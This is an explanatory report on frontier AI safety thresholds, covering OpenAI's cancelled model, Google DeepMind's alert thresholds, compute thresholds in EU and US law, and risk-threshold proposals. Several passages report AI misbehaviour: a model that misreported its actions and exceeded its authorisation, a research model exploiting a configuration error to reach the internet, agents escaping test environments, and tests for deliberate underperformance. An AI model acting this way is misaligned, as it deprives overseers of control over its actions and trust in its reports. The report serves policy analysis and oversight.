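Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. The company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

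These tests measure how a model tends to behave, while a capability threshold measures what it could do if it tried, or if somebody made it try. The remedies also differ. When a model crosses a capability threshold, OpenAI can add safeguards and release it, as it did with Astra. But if a model deceives its users, one of the intended safeguards is itself faulty. OpenAI said that a model with Astra's hacking abilities needs a very high standard of alignment, meaning that it reliably does what its developer intends. By that reasoning, GPT-6.1 failed the second half of the Critical test, which covers whether the safeguards are good enough.

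OpenAI has not published a score that a model must reach to meet this standard, so outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short or whether the company would apply the same standard again. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection also applies to the release of Astra, which went through the same internal process. In a statement on AI policy, OpenAI has since called for compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop.

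EconoTimes reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Neither kind of line prompted this second pause in training. The monitoring, which OpenAI had expanded over the summer, worked, but the error showed that the new barriers still had gaps, three weeks after the company had judged its safeguards sufficient to release Astra.

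### Did the threshold work?

The case in favour is that OpenAI acted before it was sure. It told the public within a day that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it stopped insecure work on Astra more than three weeks before it confirmed the designation. It then declared that Astra had crossed the threshold, though it could have disputed the evidence. The pause in work, the extra monitoring and the limits on access all lost it money or customers, which it would not have accepted if the policy existed only for show.

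Sceptics can answer that OpenAI promised a halt in its framework, but the result was a delay of less than four weeks. OpenAI never stopped the work on Astra that met the new security rules. It also decided what the safeguards had to achieve, built them and judged them adequate while it had a finished product waiting. It released Astra two days after announcing that the model was Critical.

The length of the delay is weak evidence either way. The Critical rule was meant to stop development until safeguards existed, and four weeks could be enough if OpenAI had prepared them well. OpenAI had been strengthening its protections against hacking since February, and the accident had forced it to secure its training systems before the finding. A much longer pause that ended with poor safeguards would have protected people less.

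A better reason for doubt is that OpenAI had not specified Critical safeguards beforehand, so nobody outside the company could check whether Astra's safeguards met the standard or the standard had been fitted to them. Irregular and the UK institute tested parts of the model, but they did not decide whether it was safe to release. The public received only a summary of the internal report that the leadership based its decision on.

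OpenAI has started to give outsiders more access. On November 16, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Two days later, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents had escaped from testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards, which would give someone other than OpenAI a say in what those safeguards must achieve.

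## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

OpenAI worked out its safeguards for a Critical model only after it suspected that it had built one. Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops the Gemini models, tries to prevent this with alert thresholds. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, places one below each capability threshold. An alert, like the emergency action levels that depend on a nuclear plant's condition, should come while there is still time to prepare. Google reported alerts for four models between spring 2025 and February 2026.

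### Critical levels and alerts

Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum abilities it would need to do so. The alert thresholds are results on tests called early warning evaluations.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the reasoning behind the alert thresholds. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the critical level. If a model reaches it, Google has to examine the model more closely and write a response plan, but does not have to stop work.

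The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level depends on how often Google tests its models. In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model. The alert had to go off before a model came within one testing interval of the critical level.

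Suppose a model would reach a critical level at 60 units of effective compute. The alert must then be triggered at or before 10 units, a sixth of that. A model at 9 units might not trigger it, but its successor would do so at the next test, at 54 units, just below the critical level. If Google instead waited for an eightfold increase, the successor would be tested at 72 units, already past the critical level.

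The version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* now in force, 3.1 (2026), contains no such figures. Google promises a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and another if a later version is substantially more capable. It may test more often, or move the alert thresholds, if progress is too fast for the existing gap. This is more flexible, but outsiders can no longer check whether a test was late.

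The gap also has to allow for improvements that need no new training. A model can score higher if it has more attempts or better scaffolding, the software that lets it plan and use other programs. Google's hacking tests count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. By the same calculation as for repeated jailbreaks of Astra, a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 40% chance of solving a task in 10 independent attempts, and a 92% chance in 50.

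Google therefore tries to test models with the tools, or "scaffolding", that people are likely to build around them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's hacking scores rose significantly after Google first published them, probably because of further training and better scaffolding.

### The cybersecurity alerts

Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the first alert in spring 2025. At the time, a model reached the critical level, called Cyber Uplift 1, if it could cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more compared with the AI tools of 2024. Google tested this with hacking puzzles that covered researching a target, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. The hard puzzles were at the level of an experienced professional.

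| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Google's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 version | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 | Alert reached, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 version | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 | Critical level not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 | Alert still met, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | 11 of 12 | Alert still met, critical level not reached |

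After the first alert, Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months. It said it would test more often and speed up work on its safeguards. By August it had put safeguards in place and was still testing more often, as promised, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Google never said how often it ran the tests.

By November the puzzles were nearly too easy to be useful. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the Gemini 2.5 models as solving 6 of the 12 hard puzzles, but their own model cards listed 4, so part of the apparent jump from 4 to 11 may come from changes in the testing. Google had expected the puzzles to become inadequate and had commissioned 13 harder ones that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of these from start to finish, which Google cited as confirmation that the model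 was below the critical level.

That is good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks alone. The critical level concerns how much the model could help a skilled attacker, and the evidence on that is weaker because a person could take over at the step where the model fails.

In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archive's summary of Google's document. By then, most of a year had passed since the first alert without any finding that a model had reached the critical level. An early warning should come well before the critical level, but Google had rewritten that level in the meantime.

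### The chemical and biological alert

On August 1, 2025, Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that works through several ideas at once, had reached an alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the critical level if it could substantially increase the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties.

The main evidence was a red-teaming exercise. Eight experts from Google and seven from outside worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought it helped substantially more than web searches at some stages. In separate written tests, the model did not consistently get past all the steps that usually stop an attacker.

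Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level itself. It released the model with filters on dangerous answers, automated monitoring backed by human reviewers, and bans for serious misuse. Before launch, an internal council reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. Google later concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

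The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level was supposed to prevent this outcome. Gemini 2.5 Pro had stayed below the same alert threshold in the spring, and Google had judged that models developed before its next regular tests were unlikely to reach the critical level. Deep Think then reached the alert threshold, and possibly the critical level, in a single assessment. Google caught this because its framework also calls for extra tests when a model looks exceptionally different from earlier ones. The safeguards were ready at launch, so the episode supports the extra tests more than the size of the gap.

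### The 2025 revision

Google revised the framework in February and September 2025. The September version, 3.0, added a critical level for harmful manipulation and changed the definitions of the existing levels. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling.

| Critical level | Before September 2025 | Since September 2025 |
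|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Significantly helps a poorly resourced attacker, greatly increasing their ability to cause mass casualties | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyber uplift | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
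| Faster AI research | Speeds up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Speeds up AI progress substantially from historical rates |

Under the new definitions, Gemini 3 Pro was below the chemical and biological alert threshold that Deep Think had reached three months earlier. Google said the revised framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. Gemini 3 Pro had improved on one set of biology questions and showed no significant change on a virology set. Red-teamers found that the model offered little beyond saving time, and an outside tester reached a similar conclusion about chemical and biological risks.

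The outside result makes it less likely that the danger looks smaller only because Google redefined it, and the company kept its safeguards in place. But a reader can't tell how much of the change came from the model and how much from the new definition. Expected harm is the right concern, since a model can produce a lot of accurate information and still be of little use to an attacker. But it is harder to measure than the old factor of ten, and Google calls its own estimates of harm from these weapons "highly uncertain".

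### What a critical level requires

Under version 3.1, a model at a critical level needs safeguards, a safety case, and approval from "the appropriate governance function" before release. For misuse, Google requires these safeguards only when it releases the model outside the company. For AI research, it also requires them for high-risk internal use. Unlike OpenAI's Critical threshold, neither rule extends these safeguards to further development.

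Google separately recommends security levels for protecting a model's weights, based on RAND's levels. It recommends "Level 2+" for the misuse thresholds, Level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, and Level 4 for one that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost. Level 2+ is RAND's second level with added protection against insiders and well-funded criminals.

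Google can go ahead with less than these security levels call for if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. It may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk of misuse if another company's public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards.

That reasoning can be correct for a single release, since an attacker who already has one dangerous model gains little from a second. But if every developer applies it, it allows the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes. Google partly limits this problem by measuring misuse abilities against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release cannot stop a Gemini model from reaching a critical level. A rival's release can still lower the safeguards that Google considers sufficient.

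The commitment to stop has also become less direct. In 2024 Google wrote that it would "put on hold further deployment or development", or take other steps such as running more precise tests, if a model reached an alert threshold before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.1 lists the conditions under which Google will accept the risk. It also says that if a model sets off an alert but is still far from the critical level, the response may include changing the alert threshold. Google needs a way to correct an alert that goes off too early, but outsiders would struggle to judge such a correction because the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not give the score that set off the cyber alert.

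### Tracked levels in 2026

Version 3.1, published on April 17, 2026, introduced two tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers a model with enough situational awareness and stealth that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

The second definition is almost identical to one that Google previously treated as a critical level. As a tracked level, it requires regular risk assessments but no safety case. This looks like a demotion, but the area now has explicit rules for accepting the risk. In 2025, Google had called the area exploratory and set no such rules.

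*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the revision as an improvement overall, particularly for its tracked levels and stronger security standard. It also calls the new governance section thin and criticizes the framework for still relying on Google's own judgement. That objection is fair, since the governance section is one paragraph long and does not name the people who decide whether a risk is acceptable.

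### Alerts that the public learns of late

Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that the card was still missing, apparently breaking promises Google had made to the American government and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. At the summit, Google had committed to disclosing its models' abilities and limitations and being open about its risk assessments.

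A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had first sent Fortune that statement a week earlier. When the card appeared, it contained the first cyber alert.

Google's reply addresses the charge that it released an untested model, but not the complaint about disclosure, because people outside the company could not see the results while the model was already in use. The delay probably did little direct harm, since Google had found the model below every critical level and would have been free to release it anyway. But if outsiders learn of an alert only after release, they cannot respond beforehand by questioning the release, testing the model themselves or strengthening their defences. Version 3.1 leaves much of this unchanged. Under it, Google "aims" to inform governments if a model at a critical level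 poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but this commitment does not cover alerts.

Google has since tried releasing models in stages. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported the first such release on September 30, 2026. Early access gives defenders time to fix weaknesses. It also suggests that Google took Argon's hacking abilities seriously, but it does not establish that the model reached an alert threshold or a critical level.

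Google published the safety documents 13 days later. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of it. Google also considered whether Argon recognised tests and did badly on purpose.

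Version 3.1 allows Google to skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Some early access for cyber defenders might qualify. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported another staged release on October 29. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list later included a card dated November 5 but had no entry for Carbon.

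## Training compute thresholds in European and American law

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States wanted a test that depended less on a developer's opinion of its own product, so they chose the amount of computation used in training. The main threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 operations. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26, ten times as many.

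### Why lawmakers count operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. Training a large model takes trillions of trillions of them. The developer can estimate the total before training starts because it has already chosen the model's size and the amount of training text, but it can't test the model's capabilities until the model exists.

Computation was also a reasonable way to identify the leading models when the EU wrote its law. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act puts models in its strictest class if they are among the most advanced of their time, and that lawmakers set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations to capture them. Only a handful of companies were making such models. The threshold therefore reflects how much computation those companies were using, not a level at which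 anyone had found that danger begins.

### The calculation for one model

The standard estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to work out how to improve it.

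For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This total is 3.6 times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The developer could stay below 10^25 by training the same model on about 4 trillion tokens, and would need almost 42 trillion to reach 10^26. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which adds to the total. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the developer counts only the parameters in use.

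### What follows in Europe

The AI Act also has a lower threshold. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language. Its developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers significant effects on the EU market and harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer must notify the Commission when a model meets the condition. According to *EU AI Act*, an unofficial guide, the developer must also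 evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

A developer can contest the presumption, but it must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* lists the factors the Commission should weigh, including the number of users, the quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

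The guidelines also address attempts to stay under the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. Training a model with 8 billion parameters this way on 1 trillion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, less than half the amount that makes a model general-purpose. But the guidelines include the large model's training compute in the total, so the small model is still considered general-purpose if the large one was.

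Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the systemic-risk duties. A developer that follows neither the code nor a recognised European standard must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The compute threshold determines who must manage systemic risk, but developers that follow the code define their own risk tiers.

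### What follows in California and New York

California was the first American state with a law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced much of its text with California's.

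| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Other test | The Commission can designate models below the number | Revenue above $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | Same as California |
| Duties start | August 2, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Publish and carry out a safety framework, send risk summaries to the state, report incidents | File disclosures, publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |

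Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, according to the official digest on CalMatters, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Developers with less revenue publish a simpler transparency report. None of these duties requires a developer to stop training when a model reaches 10^26 operations. A developer can choose to promise in its framework that it will halt at some level of capability, and the law then makes that promise binding.

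SB 53 also requires a framework to address catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has since used similar language in a draft federal bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). SB 53's figures are far below the thousands of deaths that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote into their own policies, so a framework for California has to cover disasters that those policies could leave out. But the definition gives no probability, so developers still have to judge how likely such a disaster must be before they act.

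Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they exempted risks from information that is already public in much the same form, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. The harm requirement is hard to reconcile with that purpose, because a failure that hurt nobody can be good evidence, and officials may now not hear of it.

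### Frontier models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that computation had become a poorer guide to which models are most advanced. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) weighs other measures of a model's abilities, as part of a debate about how AI companies could agree to slow down. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. That figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

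Read literally, the American laws would not count most of those models as frontier models. This probably makes little difference to Anthropic. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models, and another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, notes that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. Anthropic also has a safety framework that doesn't depend on the American threshold. The omission matters more for a company without a larger model, which could build something as capable as a leading Claude model of 2026 and fall outside both state laws. The European threshold would still apply if training took more than 10^25 operations.

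Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms. Better training methods, better data and better network designs all let a developer get more from each operation. If training becomes three times as efficient, a given ability needs a third as many operations. Anthropic's safety policy uses a threefold gain per year in its example of normal progress. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need:

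- 3.3 × 10^25 after one year
- 1.1 × 10^25 after two years
- 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, which is below both thresholds.

The real rate is difficult to measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models by combining each year's publicly known training methods with each year's public datasets, from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or nearly a doubling every year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall from the American threshold to the European one in about three and a half years.

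That may be too slow for the largest models. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, a millionth of the European threshold, and many improvements help more in bigger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for a network design that saves almost nothing at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Patel and Han also used only public methods, while companies keep some of theirs secret.

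The disclosure also showed that outsiders estimate training compute poorly. Kaplan said that public estimates for Claude had usually been too high. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 models and now thinks some of them took less than a third of that. An authority that uses compute thresholds therefore depends on developers to report compute accurately. Article 51 also counts an operation the same way whatever its numerical precision, although by Nesov's account Nvidia's Rubin chips work 4.4 times as fast in a low-precision number format as in a common higher-precision one.

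backslashN thinks the news is bad for proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller clusters may be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods new in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. Building the same model today would then take 10^26, which is still a lot of computation but right at the American threshold.

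### Compute as a first filter

The Frontier Model Forum recommends using a compute threshold only as a first filter. Used this way, it does little harm if it catches a large but harmless model, because the developer only has to do some testing and paperwork, and in Europe can contest the classification. Compute also remains closely tied to which developers are at the frontier. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that pays for running models for customers, but Kaplan, too, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

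Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake, because nobody then examines the model more closely. In Europe, the Commission can correct this mistake by using its power to designate smaller models. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) has no equivalent, although its findings state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

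Anthropic's draft federal bill would set the compute threshold at 10^25 operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Independent evaluators, whom the developers may pay, would examine companies that reach the threshold, along with their frontier models. The evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause harm on the scale that SB 53 describes. Unlike the state laws, the bill would also allow the government to block a model, but only on evidence of danger.

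David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations is too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that rich companies can absorb the costs more easily than small developers. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, suggest a much smaller gap, since a frontier model that took less than 10^26 operations is within a factor of ten of the threshold.

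Sacks's argument is stronger when applied to the future, because more companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations as computing gets cheaper. A revenue test, like the one in Anthropic's published proposal for federal law, would address much of this objection. Revenue is easy to check, and the test would exempt most startups, but revenue is not directly related to what a model can do.

### Who can change the numbers

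The Commission can change the European threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* says it must do so when advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make a change necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of July 27, 2026, which includes that year's amendments to the Act.

A compute threshold meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger should fall as better algorithms make training more efficient. In its explanation, the Commission instead favours catching only the most advanced models, which would mean raising the threshold as leading developers use more computation. It suggests that society may adapt to abilities that were once exceptional. That is reasonable for many abilities, but a model that can help with a biological weapon remains dangerous even when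 newer models can help more.

California's compute threshold is in a statute, so only the Legislature can change it. Under amendments described in a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model from 2027 and required outside audits from 2028. Newsom vetoed the bill.

New York revised its law before it took effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing changes with the legislature, but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*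 (2026). The version she signed on March 27, 2026, keeps California's compute test but replaces the spending test with a $500 million revenue test, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. A startup that spends heavily on training but has little revenue will therefore have lighter duties than under the original law.

The federal government had a compute threshold before either state did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, without a vote in Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed another order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal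 Preemption Debate* (2025). Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws. The state thresholds could therefore disappear for reasons unrelated to how well they work.

### The first year of enforcement

In November 2026, more than ten months after SB 53 took effect, California was still deciding which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports, according to Ziosi and colleagues. They also say the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns AI agents that escaped from test environments, so it gives little indication of how the state would treat a developer whose only failing was a vague framework or a late report.

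Europe's duties have applied for longer, but Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act has made systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category. The compute threshold therefore matters more in practice, because the Commission can more easily establish that training a model took more than 10^25 operations than that the model threatens society as a whole.

New York's law will give the state's Department of Financial Services rulemaking and enforcement powers from January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. That amount would pay for about 15 minutes of Anthropic's computing at the company's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026.

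## Proposals to tie AI thresholds to stated risk and a common scale

California's SB 53 describes the disasters that a developer must try to prevent, but it doesn't set the probability at which the developer has to act. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which model abilities would create more risk than that. Most of the proposals made in 2026 instead address the fact that each company measures danger in its own way. They include a public hazard scale, compulsory government tests and limits on the pace of development.

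### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

When Koessler and colleagues wrote, three companies had published capability thresholds. They mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and gave less attention to how likely the harm was. That can make a threshold too strict, for example if society has good defences against the attack the ability would enable. A company may also accept much more risk from one ability than from another without noticing.

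Koessler and colleagues would derive the threshold in three steps:

1. State a risk threshold: a severity of harm and the highest acceptable probability of it over a set period.
2. Draw up a risk model, which maps the ways a model's abilities could lead to that harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk passes the risk threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold. The risk model also helps to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

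Regulators in other industries already state such limits. In American aviation, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator considers the risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. The NRC also started from an acceptable risk of death when it set its dose limit for workers.

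Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, but those limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for certain Swiss installations and tunnels. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. The shipping industry estimated benefits from company revenue, but much of the value of a scientific discovery would not show up in revenue.

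### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 50 groups a year seriously attempt a biological attack that would kill thousands of people, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance that at least one succeeds is about:

50 × 1/100,000 = 1/2,000, or 0.05%

Suppose also that a regulator will tolerate a yearly chance of 0.1%. The risk would reach that limit if a model doubled each group's chance of success, to 2 in 100,000, so the capability threshold would be the ability to double it.

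That answer depends heavily on the number of groups, which nobody knows well. The table shows how the answer changes if the true number is ten times smaller or larger. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the risk that AI adds, so the last column uses an added-risk limit of 0.05 percentage points.

| Groups attempting an attack each year | Yearly risk without the model | Highest acceptable multiple of each group's chance, if total risk may reach 0.1% | Highest acceptable multiple, if the model may add 0.05 points |
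|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005% | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 0.05% | 2 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.5% | None, since the risk is already too high | 1.1 |

A tenfold error in the chance of success without AI would have the same effect, because only the product of the two inputs matters. In Anthropic's trial, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. If Opus 4 raised a group's chance of carrying out a real attack by the same factor, which is doubtful, it would exceed the limit if there were 50 such groups and be well within it if there were 5. Better tests of the model could not show how many groups there are.

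Small disagreements can also add up to a tenfold error. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different stages of a biological attack, and they list five, from having the idea to releasing the weapon. If a group that has completed the earlier stages has a 10% chance of completing the next one, its overall chance is:

0.10⁵ = 1 in 100,000

If the assessors instead put each stage at 16%, the overall chance is about 10 in 100,000. Few experts could say confidently whether the right figure is 10% or 16%. The same arithmetic makes a dangerous model hard to recognise. A model that raised the chance at every stage from 10% to 11.5% would double the overall chance, but tests of any single stage would show little change.

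The choice of limit matters just as much. If the regulator copied the British figure and let a model add only 1 in a million to the yearly risk, the model could raise each group's chance of success by no more than 0.2%, which is too small a change for any trial to detect. The British figure applies to one kind of transport in one country, so a limit for attacks anywhere in the world could reasonably be higher. Someone would still have to decide how much higher.

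### How much weight the estimates can bear

Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable", because there are few past incidents to learn from and because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers. They therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient based on the risk estimates if it had good reason to distrust them or if the capability brought large benefits. Exceeding a risk threshold could trigger more tests or a notice to the regulator, which might have the power to veto a release.

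The argument for stating a risk threshold anyway is that it keeps a company from estimating its risk and then calling the result acceptable, whatever it is. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. In the example, a company that assumed 5 groups instead of 50 would get a capability threshold several times more lenient, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. An intelligence agency could also supply the number of likely attackers, so the company would estimate only what its model adds.

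The choice of baseline gives companies more leeway. If companies count the risk they expect from their rivals' future models as part of the background, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to do so. The time period also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a weapon that takes several years to develop.

These weaknesses are serious enough that nobody should stop or approve a model based on such a calculation alone. The calculation is still worth doing, because a capability threshold written without one depends on the same assumptions but leaves them unstated. With the calculation, two people who disagree about whether doubling an attacker's chances is too much can at least find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or about how many deaths to risk.

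### Draft laws without a probability

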